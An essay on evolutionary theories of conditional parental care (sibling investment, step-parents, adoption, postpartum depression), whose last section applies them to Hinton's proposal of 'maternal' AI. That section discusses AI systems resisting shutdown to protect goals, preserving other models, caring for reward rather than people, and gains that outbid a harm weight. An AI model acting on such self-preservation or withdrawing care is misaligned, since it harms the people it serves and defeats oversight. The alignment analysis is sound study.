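Economists say parents reinforce a difference between their children if they give more to the one with the better start, and compensate if they give more to the other. Datar, Kilburn and Loughran (2010), in *Endowments and Parental Investments in Infancy and Early Childhood*, found that American parents reinforced differences in birth weight. Children of normal birth weight were 5 to 11 per cent more likely than their low-birth-weight siblings to be breastfed, have routine check-ups, be vaccinated and attend preschool. If parents breastfed 60 of every 100 lighter children, they would breastfeed about 63 to 67 of every 100 heavier siblings.

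Breastfeeding is a doubtful measure of preference, though. In their review of this research, *Fetal Origins and Parental Responses*, Almond and Mazumder (2013) note that premature babies may be unable to breastfeed at first. In *Child Wantedness and Low Weight at Birth*, a study of Roma families, children born above 2,500 grams had about 6.5 times the odds of ever being breastfed compared with lighter babies. Some of that gap may be due to small babies' difficulty feeding rather than their mothers' preferences.

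In *The Production of Human Capital*, Aizer and Cunha used psychologists' ratings of how American mothers behaved with their eight-month-old babies. Mothers were warmer and more responsive to the siblings who had been better developed at birth. This tendency was stronger in larger families, as one would expect if parents with fewer resources for each child concentrate them on the strongest. But as with Mann's twins, the babies' own temperaments may have affected how their mothers treated them.

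Other comparisons found the opposite. Almond and Mazumder describe a Chilean study in which parents invested more in the sibling who had been lighter at birth, but did not treat twins differently from each other. *Reinforcement or compensation?* found that parents in Ethiopia, on average, gave more support for learning to the less able child.

Parents can also do both at once. Yi, Heckman and colleagues (2015), in *Early Health Shocks, Intra-household Resource Allocation and Child Outcomes*, studied Chinese twins aged 11 on average. When one twin had had a serious health problem before the age of three, parents spent 305 yuan more on that twin's health than on the other's, but 182 yuan less on that twin's education. A working-paper version estimates that the extra health care halved the harm done by the early illness, but worsened the illness's effect on schooling by 30 per cent.

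These parents compensated the weaker twin through medical spending but reinforced the healthier twin's advantage through school fees. The theory predicts that parents will direct care where it makes the most difference. Medicine does more for a sick child than for a healthy one, while schooling may do more for the healthy twin, who misses fewer lessons. A study that measured only one kind of spending would have missed half of this pattern.

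### How income affects the choice

Suppose a year of school costs 100 per child. Parents of two who have 200 can send both children, but those with 100 can send only one, because splitting the money would leave neither child with a place. Poor parents may therefore treat their children less equally than rich parents who care just as much about fairness.

In *Parental Investments and Intra-household Inequality in Child Human Capital*, Giannola (2022) tested this with parents in the slums of Cuttack, India. He asked how much they thought schooling would raise the earnings of children of different ability, then had them divide money between two imaginary children. Parents thought schooling would benefit the abler child more, and gave that child more. They divided the money more unequally when there was less of it. Because Giannola measured the expected benefit before the choice, his study is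 a fairer test of the theory than most. But the benefit he measured was future earnings, not survival.

Many parents give up a lot for equality between their children when their choices have real consequences. Gehrke and González Amador (2026), in *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, asked 246 Mexican parents to divide nine tokens between two of their own children in each of six scenarios. The tokens bought sessions of a course, and the researchers carried out one of the six choices. Parents did not know which child was which, so they could not favour a son or a firstborn. About 13 per cent chose to make the children's results as equal as possible, even where this reduced the total benefit by almost 90 per cent. About 11 per cent chose the largest total, whichever child got it, and the rest fell in between.

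In Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani's *Not Playing Favorites* (2025), parents gave up 15 to 45 per cent of their earnings from the experiments to give their children equal opportunities. Only the parents in richer countries also cared about equal results.

Surveys of actual care are less consistent. Almond and Mazumder report that in a study by Amy Hsin, American mothers with less than 12 years of schooling spent more time with the heavier sibling, while better-educated mothers spent more with the lighter one. Datar and colleagues found no such difference by education. In twin studies, advantaged American parents gave more intellectual stimulation to the abler twin, but advantaged German parents gave more help with schoolwork to the twin with lower grades.

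Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying events that change one child's prospects for reasons unrelated to the family. When a programme in Tanzania gave women iodine, which the fetal brain needs to develop normally, parents were more likely to breastfeed and vaccinate the children who had benefited in the womb. They also invested more in those children's siblings. *The effects of a nutrient supplementation intervention in Ghana on parents' investments* reports a trial that found very little evidence that parents changed what they gave to either the treated child or its siblings.

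Almond and Mazumder concluded in 2013 that parents often reinforce differences between their children and seldom compensate for them. Gehrke and González Amador now call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because the answer depends so much on the kind of care. In 2025, Alexander Jensen and McKell Jorgensen-Wells published a broader meta-analysis of favouritism, covering more than 19,000 people. They found that parents slightly favoured daughters and children who were conscientious or agreeable, which is far milder than selective neglect.

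### Disabled children

A disabled child may need care for decades and may never have children, so the theory seems to predict that parents will often withhold care, as they did in the many societies that killed deformed newborns. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lisa Jones and colleagues estimated that disabled children's odds of suffering violence were 3.7 times those of other children. In 2022 Zuyi Fang and colleagues combined 98 studies and put the ratio at 2.1. Both analyses counted violence by anyone, including other children, so neither ratio measures the danger from parents.

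The ratios also don't show that disability led to the violence. Shaking a baby can cause permanent brain damage, and years of abuse can contribute to the behavioural problems that many studies count as disabilities. Poverty or a mother's heavy drinking can raise the risk of both disability and maltreatment. Disabled children also see more doctors and social workers, who may notice abuse that would otherwise stay hidden.

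Studying conditions that begin before birth is one way to avoid the first problem. Miriam Maclean and colleagues (2017) linked official records for more than half a million children born in Western Australia. Disabled children were about 10 per cent of the population but 26 per cent of those with an allegation of maltreatment, so they were roughly three times as likely as other children to have one. The risk was high for children with conduct disorder or intellectual disability. But after the researchers adjusted for family circumstances, children with Down syndrome were at no greater risk than children without a disability.

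Abuse cannot cause Down syndrome, and parents usually learn of the condition at or before birth. If parents withheld care mainly because of a child's prospects, these children should have been at high risk of maltreatment. However, the parents may not be typical, since some of those least willing to raise such a child will have ended the pregnancy or given up the baby. The records also include only reported maltreatment, so they can't rule out milder favouritism.

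Many parents give a disabled child more than its siblings. In 1992 Susan McHale and Vicki Pawletko compared families in which the younger of two children did or did not have an intellectual disability. Mothers gave the younger child more attention in both groups, but the difference was larger when that child was disabled. How much mothers invest in a vulnerable child may also depend on their resources. David Beaulieu and Daphne Bugental (2008) found that mothers with more resources invested more in infants at high medical risk than in those at low risk, while mothers with few resources did the reverse.

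Extra care for a disabled child is compatible with the theory if it greatly improves the child's prospects and does little harm to its siblings. It is harder to explain why parents spend decades looking after a son or daughter who will never have children when this does real harm to their other children. Selection may have produced an attachment that, once formed, does not depend on how many grandchildren the child is likely to provide.

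### The dispute over step-parents

A step-parent shares almost no genes with the child by descent, so Hamilton's rule gives no direct reason to invest in it. Daly and Wilson proposed that parental love evolved to favour a person's own children, and that stepchildren would therefore face more mistreatment on average. They see killings of stepchildren as a by-product of weaker affection, because affection normally restrains people from lashing out at a child. They did not claim that men gain by killing stepchildren, in the way that male langurs may gain by killing infants. Most step-parents treat their stepchildren well, which Daly and Wilson explain partly as a way of keeping the child's parent as a partner.

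The size of the difference depends heavily on what researchers count.

| Outcome | Place | Risk to stepchildren, compared with children of two genetic parents or of the man concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed abuse, under age 3 | United States, 1976 | About 7 times |
| Fatal accident, under age 5 | Australia | 2 to 15 times |
| Fatal beating by father or stepfather, under age 5 | Canada, 1974–90 | About 120 times |
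| Killing by father or stepfather, under age 5 | Britain, 2019 analysis | About 16 times, or 6 after allowing for the man's age |

Even the Canadian figure implies that about one young stepchild in 3,100 died this way each year. In the British analysis, Gavin Nobes and colleagues tried to repeat Daly and Wilson's work with newer data. Stepfathers tend to be younger than other fathers, and young men are more violent, which explains part of the gap. Above the age of four, stepchildren were at no greater risk of being killed.

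The Australian deaths, many of them drownings, are closer to neglect than to violence. Children living with a single genetic parent were not at significantly higher risk than those living with two, so the number of adults available to watch the child does not explain the difference. A study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, found that they spent more time and money on their genetic children than on their stepchildren, but still gave their stepchildren a good deal.

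In 2000 Hans Temrin, Susanne Buchmayer and Magnus Enquist reported that step-parents were not over-represented among people who had killed children in Sweden. Daly and Wilson replied that the analysis had not properly allowed for age. Very young children are the most likely to be killed but the least likely to have a step-parent.

Combining age groups can hide a difference in risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 10 million children under five, of whom 1 per cent have a step-parent, and 30 million older children, of whom 10 per cent do. Parents kill 10 per million of the young children in genetic families, 80 per million of the young stepchildren, and 1 per million of all older children. Stepchildren are then 7.8 per cent of all children and 8 per cent of the 137 victims, so they seem to face no extra risk, although the young ones face eight times the risk of young children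 in genetic families. When Daly and Wilson looked only at Swedish children under five, they also found that stepchildren faced about eight times the risk.

In 2011, Temrin and other colleagues analysed more years of data. This time they found more killings in stepfamilies, but doubted that the lack of a genetic tie was the cause. In homes where the killer had both genetic children and stepchildren, the two were equally likely to be victims. Because this compares children within the same family, poverty or a violent household cannot explain the result. But such homes are few, and comparisons of non-fatal abuse found that stepchildren fared worse. Daly and Wilson cite two samples of abusive homes with both kinds of child, in which the parent had singled out the stepchildren in 9 of 10 cases and 19 of 22.

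The philosopher David Buller raised a different objection, that officials may be quicker to record an injury as abuse if there is a stepfather in the home. Daly and Wilson answered that such bias should matter least for killings, which are hard to overlook, yet the gap is largest there. Their answer is fairly strong for fatal beatings, though officials can still record a killing as an accident.

The higher risk to young stepchildren is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the early Canadian figure suggests. Its cause is less certain. A stepfather often meets the child after infancy, so he may have missed the months of daily care in which other parents become attached. Comparing stepfathers who arrived soon after birth with similar men who arrived years later would help separate the effect of early contact from the effect of genes.

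### Adoptive parents

Adoptive parents are usually no more closely related to the child genetically than step-parents are, but they do not seem to pose the same danger. In Dutch records of maltreatment, Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found more cases than expected in stepfamilies and fewer than expected in adoptive families.

Adoptive parents also compare well on ordinary care. Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) compared the money, time and attention that families gave their children in a large American survey of young schoolchildren. Couples who had adopted gave more than couples raising their genetic children. The adoptive couples were also richer and better educated, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found that the two groups gave similar amounts.

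Kyle Gibson (2009) compared adopted and genetic children raised by the same American parents. The parents had invested more in the adopted children, particularly in their education. The adopted children had had more trouble with the law, drugs and mental illness, so the parents may have been compensating, as the Chinese parents did when they spent more on the sick twin's health.

Most adoptive parents badly wanted a child, and agencies screen them for income, health and criminal records. Stepfathers aren't screened, and may have wanted the mother more than her child. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show that genes make no difference to how parents feel. The anthropologist Joan Silk found that in the Pacific islands, where adoption is common, people mostly adopted relatives, and that parents with both adopted and genetic children tended to leave more property to the genetic ones.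 Adoptive parents may therefore give equal care during childhood and still favour their genetic children in inheritance.

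## Clinical studies: is postpartum depression a signal of too little support?

Mothers who become depressed after a birth often give their babies less care. The anthropologist Edward Hagen has proposed that the depression evolved partly because it reduces care when a mother has too little help or a baby with poor prospects. If he is right, clinical studies of postpartum depression show what conditional care feels like to the mother.

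Psychiatrists diagnose postpartum depression when a new mother has a major depressive episode, which means at least two weeks of low mood or loss of interest, along with other symptoms such as guilt, poor sleep or exhaustion. *Social support during pregnancy and the risk of postpartum depression* notes that the American diagnostic manual counts episodes that begin within four weeks of the birth, but many researchers count any episode in the first year. The same paper cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 13 per cent of mothers have the condition, and a 2021 meta-analysis of 565 studies from 80 countries that found 17.2 per cent. Many studies use the Edinburgh scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, and rates based on questionnaires are higher than rates based on doctors' diagnoses.

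The "baby blues" are much more common and much milder than postpartum depression, and pass within about two weeks. Postpartum psychosis is much rarer, affecting one or two mothers in a thousand. It usually begins within days or weeks of the birth, with delusions, hallucinations or confusion, and is a medical emergency. Some of the later killings linked to mental illness involve psychosis, but Hagen's hypothesis is about depression.

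### From low mood to a strike

Hagen (1999), in *The functions of postpartum depression*, applied the theory of conditional care to low mood after a birth. His argument has four steps:

1. A mother has too little help, or her baby is unwell, so raising it is likely to leave her with fewer surviving children overall.
2. She feels low. The feeling works like physical pain, which makes an injured person stop what is hurting them.
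3. She loses interest in the baby and does less for it, which saves effort for her other children, including those not yet born.
4. The baby's father and relatives also stand to lose if it dies, so they have a reason to do more.

Hagen calls the first three steps together the psychological pain hypothesis. He added the fourth partly because, as he wrote in Scientific American, few depressed parents abandon a newborn. Pain also did not seem to explain the most disabling symptoms well. A mother who can hardly eat, move or take an interest in anything neglects herself and her older children as well as the baby. Hagen compares her to a worker on strike, who withholds work from everyone until the terms improve.

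For example, suppose raising a baby is worth 0.5 of a surviving child to each parent, but the mother loses 0.7 through the work and the father loses 0.1. Continuing leaves her 0.2 worse off and him 0.4 better off, so he has no reason to change anything. If she stops, whether or not she plans to make him help, the baby dies and he gains nothing. He would do better to take on 0.3 of her losses, which would leave each of them 0.1 ahead.

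### How the rival accounts differ

Doctors usually regard postpartum depression as an illness. *Postpartum Depression*, a review of possible biomarkers, describes a stress-vulnerability model, in which stress brings on symptoms in women whose genes, hormones or habits of thought make them susceptible. Hormones matter for some women. In 2000, Miki Bloch and colleagues gave 16 women who were not pregnant high doses of oestrogen and progesterone and then withdrew them, to imitate the fall after a birth. None of the eight women without a history of postpartum depression developed mood symptoms, but five of the eight with a history did. These five had no new baby, so they could not have been giving one up or withholding care to get more support.

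Postpartum depression could be an evolved response with hormones as its proximate cause. But if hormones caused the depression whatever a mother's circumstances, it would be a poor guide to whether she had enough support to raise the baby.

| Question | Hagen's hypothesis | Illness account |
|---|---|---|
| Are mothers with little support more depressed? | Yes, in proportion to the shortage | Yes, if stress triggers the illness |
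| Are mothers of unwell babies more depressed? | Yes | Yes, because a sick baby is stressful |
| Are first-time mothers over 35 less depressed? | Yes, because they have few later chances to have a child | No particular reason to expect it |
| Does the partner do more? | Yes, if he values the baby | Perhaps, to cover for someone who is ill |
| Do the mother's other children benefit? | Yes, on average, in ancestral conditions | No, they are likely to suffer too |

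Most of the research concerns the first two questions, on which the accounts agree. The last question is the only one that would clearly distinguish between them, and it has been studied the least.

### Support, sick babies and unwanted pregnancies

In 2001 the nursing researcher Cheryl Beck combined the results of 84 studies. Postpartum depression correlated with poor social support at about 0.4, with a difficult infant temperament at about 0.33 and with an unplanned or unwanted pregnancy at only about 0.15. Depression during pregnancy was a slightly better predictor than any of these, at about 0.45. The weak link with unwanted pregnancy fits poorly with Hagen's hypothesis, since these mothers should have the most reason to withdraw, although many of them may have come to want the baby by the time it was born. The links with support and temperament are hard to interpret because a depressed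 mother may see her family as less helpful and her baby as more difficult than they are.

Kardum, Hudek-Knezevic and colleagues (2022), in *Postnatal maternal mood provides evidence for the psychic pain hypothesis*, partly avoided this problem. They measured the moods of 150 women in late pregnancy and again one to three months after the birth. They also used the babies' Apgar scores, which staff give within minutes of birth based on breathing, heartbeat and colour. Low Apgar scores and poor family support predicted low mood after the birth, even after accounting for the mother's mood in pregnancy. Depression that began weeks after the birth can't have lowered the baby's Apgar score, but a hard labour might have affected both the score and the mother's mood.

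Low mood also seems to rise with the number of problems. Hagen and Thornhill (2017), in *Testing the psychological pain hypothesis for postnatal depression*, analysed 642 births that older women had described in an online survey. The average Edinburgh score was 5.9 for births with no recorded risk factor and 11.1 for those with five or more. But individual scores varied widely, from 0 to 27 among births with four risk factors. Hagen and Thornhill suggest that the survey measured the mothers' circumstances too crudely, which is likely. It also relied on memories, often decades old, and a woman who remembers a miserable year may remember less help than she received.

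### What partners did

*Depression as bargaining* (Hagen, 2002) tested the fourth step with a postal survey of 129 American and Canadian families with a young baby. A strike makes sense only for someone who can't easily walk away, so Hagen measured this constraint by asking parents how much an abortion would have damaged their marriage. Among the 45 mothers with an unplanned or unwanted pregnancy, he expected those who felt most constrained to be the most depressed. This held among the 23 who felt less than the maximum constraint, with a correlation of 0.41. The 22 who felt fully constrained were no more depressed than the rest. Hagen suggests that they had little hope of winning better terms, but he came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

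Hagen also compared each parent's depression with changes in the other's share of childcare. Mothers did more when fathers were depressed, with a correlation of 0.35 in 49 families. The evidence that fathers did more when mothers were depressed matters more to the hypothesis, but is much weaker. Of 58 fathers with an older child, 42 reported no change in how much care they gave. Hagen found a correlation of 0.42 only after excluding these men, and even then it fell just short of statistical significance in the remaining 16. Excluding them removed the cases most likely to count against the hypothesis, since a father who does nothing extra while his wife is depressed is evidence against it. Depressed parents' partners did not take on more of the housework.

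The survey gave some support to the prediction about age, since first-time mothers over 35 had lower depression scores than younger ones, but there were only nine mothers in the older group. Later studies of whether a mother's depression leads the father to do more have had mixed results, as Hagen and Thornhill acknowledge. They point to a refinement of the theory in which a strike reveals how much each parent values the baby, so a father who does not value it will not respond. This refinement is reasonable, but it means a father's inaction can fit the theory as well as his help does. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much the father values the baby before the mother becomes depressed.

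### Fewer later children

*Postnatal depression and reproductive success in modern, low-fertility contexts* (Myers, Burger and Johns, 2016) reports the online survey. It covered every birth of 306 women past menopause, most of whom had raised their children in Britain. Women who had been depressed after their first baby had 1.94 children on average, compared with 2.33 for the others. Most of the difference came from third births. Myers and colleagues took this as evidence that the depression is harmful and not an adaptation. They also checked whether it was less harmful for women in poor circumstances, as an adaptive response might be. Two of their 60 tests for such differences were significant, fewer than the three expected by chance.

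Hagen and Thornhill replied that a mother in poor circumstances may do best to stop at two children and give each more. They also argued that an evolved response need not raise fertility today. Researchers should instead look for evidence of design, they argued, such as symptoms that match a mother's circumstances.

Myers, Burger and Johns (2017), in *Reply to Hagen and Thornhill*, then looked at 83 women whose circumstances had been poor at the first birth but had improved by the second. If depression after the first birth had brought more help, the women who had been depressed should have been more likely to have a third child. Instead, their odds of having one were 70 per cent lower, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 11 to 90 per cent. If half of the other women had a third child, a 70 per cent reduction in the odds would mean that about 23 per cent of the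 women who had been depressed did.

This counts against the idea that depression reliably brings lasting help. It does not refute the first three steps, since a woman may avoid another pregnancy because she dreads a repeat of the last one, and her existing children may benefit. But supporters of the hypothesis could have counted either more births or fewer as support for it. Neither side measured how the existing children fared.

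### Hunter-gatherers and the mismatch account

Others see postpartum depression as a result of modern life. On this mismatch account, women evolved to raise babies among relatives but now often raise them alone, and they eat differently, exercise less and wean earlier. *Lonely, stressed-out moms* focuses mostly on the loss of company and help, and on how little practice many women have had with babies before their own. Both accounts attribute the depression to a lack of support, but only Hagen's gives it a function.

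If the mismatch account is right, depression should be rare where mothers still live among kin. For *Postpartum Maternal Mood Among Hadza Foragers of Tanzania* (2019), Herlosky, Benyshek and colleagues gave the Edinburgh scale to 23 Hadza women with babies under a year old and interviewed them about happiness. Many had serious mood disturbances, at rates similar to or higher than those in poor countries generally. The women linked their unhappiness to pain, anxiety and broken sleep.

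The Hadza result is a problem for Hagen too. Herlosky (2018), in *Postpartum Maternal Mood among Hadza Foragers*, found no link between a woman's score and who lived in her household, or whether her own mother was in camp. With 23 women, though, only a correlation above about 0.4 would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one in Beck's review. Having her mother in camp may also not mean that a woman gets much help.

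In *Perinatal sadness among Shuar women*, Hagen and Barrett (2007) report that Shuar mothers in the Ecuadorian Amazon explain sadness around a birth much as the theory does, so the idea makes sense to mothers far from any clinic. But their explanations, like the reasons people give for infanticide, may not identify the cause.

Tiredness is a simpler explanation of how lack of help could lead to depression. Gunst, Sundén and colleagues (2021), in *Postpartum depression and mother–offspring conflict over maternal investment*, surveyed 1,598 Finnish mothers six months after birth. Mothers whose babies woke more at night had more symptoms, apparently because they slept worse. Haig thought that babies who wake at night to suckle delay the birth of the next sibling. Gunst and colleagues suggest that night waking also delays it by tiring the mother, which would make depression a by-product of parent–offspring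 conflict. They had expected frequent breastfeeding to add to the strain, but mothers who breastfed more had fewer symptoms. A mother with nobody to take a turn at night will sleep less, whatever the reason her baby wakes.

### Objections and replies

Lack of support, money troubles and bad relationships also predict depression in people without a baby. Smith, in *Psychological pain and life history*, found that the risk factors she studied had the same effect on women aged 20 to 44 whether or not they had recently given birth. Hagen accepts this and treats postpartum depression as a model for depression in general. But if the same causes have the same effect without a baby, the evidence gives little reason to think that postpartum depression evolved specifically to regulate infant care.

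Depression may also drive away the people whose help a mother needs. Myers and colleagues note that depressed mothers often isolate themselves and refuse offers of help, and that their marriages suffer. Hagen and Thornhill answer that a strike is a form of conflict, so some hostility is expected. Anger also provokes hostility, yet it often wins concessions. The comparison to a strike is weaker for a woman who turns down help, since a striker would normally accept better terms.

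A third difficulty is that women with wanted, healthy babies and supportive partners also become depressed, and their babies may develop more slowly as a result. Hagen and Thornhill compare this to an immune system that sometimes reacts when there is no infection. Selection can favour an oversensitive alarm if false alarms do little harm, as when someone runs from a harmless snake. But withdrawing from a healthy baby can do serious harm, and about 30 per cent of depressed mothers in community samples are still depressed after the first year.

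Twin and family studies attribute 25 to 54 per cent of the variation in postpartum depression to inheritance, which needs explaining if all women have the same mechanism, as hypothesized. Hagen and Thornhill reply that women may inherit sensitivity to stress, or traits that lead them into hard circumstances. Both explanations are possible, but the first is close to the stress-vulnerability model.

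### What trials of support and treatment show

Trials can test whether too little support causes depression by changing how much support mothers get. In Sheffield, Jane Morrell and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 623 new mothers to usual care or to up to ten home visits from a support worker, who helped with the baby and the housework. Six weeks after the birth, the two groups were about equally depressed. However, these were ordinary mothers, and many already had enough help.

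In Ontario, Cindy-Lee Dennis and colleagues (2009) chose 701 women who had raised depression scores within two weeks of giving birth. Half of them received telephone calls from a volunteer who had recovered from postpartum depression. At 12 weeks, 14 per cent of these women scored above the cut-off for likely depression, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Support therefore affects mood in women at risk. But a volunteer on the telephone can't feed a baby or get up at night, so the calls hardly changed how much care the mother had to provide. Hagen could answer that mothers respond to signs that they have allies. It seems at least as likely that sympathetic company relieves distress whether or not someone has a baby.

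Psychological treatment can reduce mothers' depression even when their families remain poor. Atif Rahman and colleagues (2008) trained health workers in rural Pakistan to give a form of cognitive behavioural therapy to depressed pregnant women. Six months after the birth, 23 per cent of the treated women were depressed, compared with 53 per cent of those who received ordinary visits. Both parents in the treated group reported playing more with the baby. If a mother's depression works like a strike that makes the father help, he might be expected to do less once she recovers. But the health workers had also encouraged families to support the mother, which could explain why fathers played more. In a 2024 trial, also in Pakistan, Pamela Surkan and colleagues treated anxious women during pregnancy. Six weeks after the birth, 12 per cent of the treated women were depressed, compared with 41 per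 cent of those given usual care.

Drugs relieve postpartum depression without any change in a mother's circumstances. Kristina Deligiannidis and colleagues (2023) gave 196 women with severe postpartum depression either zuranolone, a tablet taken for two weeks, or a placebo. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 15.6 points with the drug and 11.6 with the placebo. This doesn't refute Hagen, because a painkiller also works while the injury remains. A better test would be to give some depressed mothers regular practical help and others the same hours of friendly conversation. If the help lifted their mood no more than the conversation did, it would be hard to argue that the depression tracks the burden of raising the baby.

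### Treatment and the risk of harm

Even if Hagen is right, his hypothesis doesn't justify withholding treatment. A response that once left women with more descendants can still make a mother miserable and harm a baby she wants. Hagen called the proposed functions "far from proved" in Scientific American, and urged anyone with postpartum depression to see a doctor because antidepressants and talking therapies are effective. The evidence on support gives doctors a reason to ask a mother about sleep, money, her partner and violence at home, as well as her symptoms. If the partner is violent, encouraging him to be more involved could put her in danger.

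Most depressed mothers do not harm their infants. In a study by Kay Jennings and colleagues, 41 per cent of depressed mothers of young children had thought of harming the child, compared with 7 per cent of other mothers, but acting on such thoughts is rare. Of every 100,000 American infants, about 7 die by homicide, and at least 13,000 would have a depressed mother. Even if depressed mothers had committed all 7 killings, which is far from the case, fewer than 1 in 1,800 of them would have killed her baby.

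## What conditional care implies for AI systems modelled on parents

Geoffrey Hinton expects capable AI systems to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that people could keep dominating systems smarter than themselves. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he offered an alternative, saying that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes a shorter version: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

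People can use this comparison to support three claims. The first is that such care can exist, since mothers give it. The second is that developers should find out what makes a mother care and build something similar. The third, and boldest, is that a system with a mother's concern would keep it as it grew more powerful. Hinton seems to make this last claim too, since he added that most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct".

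The evidence that parental care is conditional does little to weaken the claim that such care can exist. One devoted mother would be enough to prove that claim, and wild monkey and ape mothers rarely abandon an infant once they have begun to carry it. But saying that a mother is "controlled" by her baby overstates the baby's power, which comes entirely from her concern.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). But a developer trying to copy the mechanism of parental care would not need oxytocin if some other process had the same effect. Deciding what to leave out would be harder, because in mice the cells that produce care also respond to hunger.

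Boran adds that simulated caring does not guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change. Conditional care matters most to the proposal here, because the tamarin mothers who abandoned their infants for lack of help suggest that real caring does not guarantee behaviour either.

### The argument from conditional care

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Parental care evolved because it helped parents' genes to spread.
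2. It therefore responds to cues that once indicated how much care would cost the parent and how much it would help the infant.
3. A system that copied parental care would copy these responses.
4. At some point the cues would turn against people.
5. The system would then withdraw its care.

Biologists have good evidence for the first premise as an ultimate explanation. It doesn't explain every failure of care, since no one has found any benefit to the abusive macaques or the hamsters deficient in vitamin B3.

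The evidence supports only a weaker version of the second premise, that parental care responds to some cues at some stages. Golden hamsters cull large litters, but a mother's age is a poor guide to how much care she gives. A cue can also affect care at one stage and hardly at all later. For example, repeated contact with pups stops hungry virgin mice from attacking them.

Biology can't settle the third premise, because it depends on what developers copy. The fourth requires something in the system's situation to correspond to hunger or a rival infant. If both are true, the conclusion follows, and it would matter even if it rarely came true. Macaque mothers in the Yerkes colony abandoned 1 to 3 per cent of their infants. Most people would call their care dependable, but a population that relied on a single system would need care that failed less often.

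### Two meanings of "instrumental"

A mother's care is instrumental only if she looks after her child in order to get something else. A shorter version of the objection is that her care is merely a means of spreading her genes, so she will drop it when it stops serving that end. This confuses the reason care evolved with the mother's motive.

Caring for a child for its own sake can be told apart from caring as a means to an end when the care stops serving that end and the carer knows it. When parents in eighteenth-century Paris stopped paying the village nurse, she handed the baby to a foundling hospital. By contrast, many parents look after a disabled son or daughter for decades, knowing that he or she will never have children, which they would not do if they cared for the sake of their genes.

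An AI system that developers reward for helping people might come to want people to be well, or it might come to want the reward and help people in order to get it. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases for as long as helping people was the best way to earn the reward.

But clearing up the confusion does not show that care will last, because care can be sincere and still conditional, as Bahimi's seems to have been. Even if developers could prove that a system cared about people for their own sake, they would still need to know what might weaken that care.

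### Four replies

The most direct reply is that designers can omit the cues. A developer has no reason to make care depend on the carer's own prospects, as selection did. Omitting the cues would defeat the third premise, but it is hard to do because developers train a large network on examples and do not list the cues it should use. If the examples come from human writing, they include parents who gave up a child and the reasons they gave. Some cues are also needed for good care. A carer must notice that an infant is too weak to feed, and can respond by trying harder or by giving up. Designers therefore need to stop the carer from giving up while keeping the information that triggers that response.

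A second reply is that established care is often robust. This is true of experienced mice and most primate mothers, but only under the conditions in which they have been observed. A more capable AI system would also have options that nobody had seen it face, whereas a macaque mother's options stay much the same all her life.

A third reply is that adoptive parents care for unrelated children about as well as other parents do, so an AI system would not need to be related to people to care about them. But adoptive parents have brains that evolved for raising children, and agencies also screen them. Screening can find people who are able to care but can't create that ability, so a developer would have to create it in an AI system as well as screen for it.

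The last reply is that scarcity makes some triage unavoidable. A doctor with two patients and one dose has to leave one untreated, and we don't call her uncaring. A system that looked after millions of people would face such choices constantly. This is a fair point against demanding unconditional care, but it covers only cases where the carer withholds help from one person to give it to another. Scarcity wouldn't excuse the doctor if she kept the dose to sell. The objection to Hinton's proposal is mostly about cases like that, in which the system itself gains by withholding care.

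### What could act as hunger or a rival

In an AI system, the equivalent of hunger would be anything that signals a threat to its goal or operation and also affects how it treats people. Possible examples include a draining battery, a missed target, a shortage of computing time, and news that developers plan to replace it.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently intelligent system can develop behaviour that protects a goal if it has the goal, some information, the means to act and the freedom to use them. Such a system could resist being switched off without wanting to live. A delivery robot, for example, may resist only because being switched off would stop it from delivering its parcel.

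For an AI system, the equivalent of a rival offspring would be anyone or anything else with a claim on the same care. The obvious examples are other users and the company that runs the system, whose instructions may conflict with a user's interests. Another AI system could also be a rival. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions research by Potter and colleagues on models acting to preserve another model.

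Future people might also compete with present people for a system's care, as a mother's later children compete with her current ones. A system that cared about the total number of people, or about humanity as a whole, could treat any one person as replaceable. Caring about particular people would avoid this, but the system would then have no way to choose between them when it could not help everyone.

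### Why a weight can be outbid

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had begun work on his proposal. "Not really," he replied, and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." The simplest way to build such care is to weight harm to people heavily in the system's decisions.

Suppose an action brings the system a gain G and does people harm H, and the system multiplies the harm by a weight w. It takes the harmful action whenever

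G > wH

Any weight above 1 means the AI cares about people more than itself, at least in these units. With a weight of 10, it refuses to do people 1 unit of harm for a gain of 9 to itself, but does it for a gain of 11. With a weight of 1,000, the gain has to exceed 1,000. Hamilton's rule has the same form, with relatedness as the weight on a relative's benefit, so selection also produces care that a large enough loss to the carer can override.

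A fixed penalty on harmful options is enough to rule them out if the possible gains have a ceiling. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint dated November 2026, calculates that if every option is worth between −M and M to the system, the penalty must exceed 2M. If M is 10, for example, the only harmless option might be worth −10 and a harmful one 10. A penalty of 20 would then produce a tie, and a penalty of 21 would make the harmless option score higher. But Hinton is worried about systems that keep becoming more capable, and nobody can say in advance how much such a system might gain.

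### A veto in place of a weight

Balogh explores the alternative in a simulated world. A small neural network, called the child, has its own task, which gives it a reward at every step. Occasionally a person gets thirsty and asks for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. Serving the person earns a token of thanks worth 3. The water may be poisoned, and the child can use a step to replace it. A second network, the mother, supervises the child's training and then leaves. The machine plays the child because, Balogh argues, it has to learn to care before it can act as anyone's mother.

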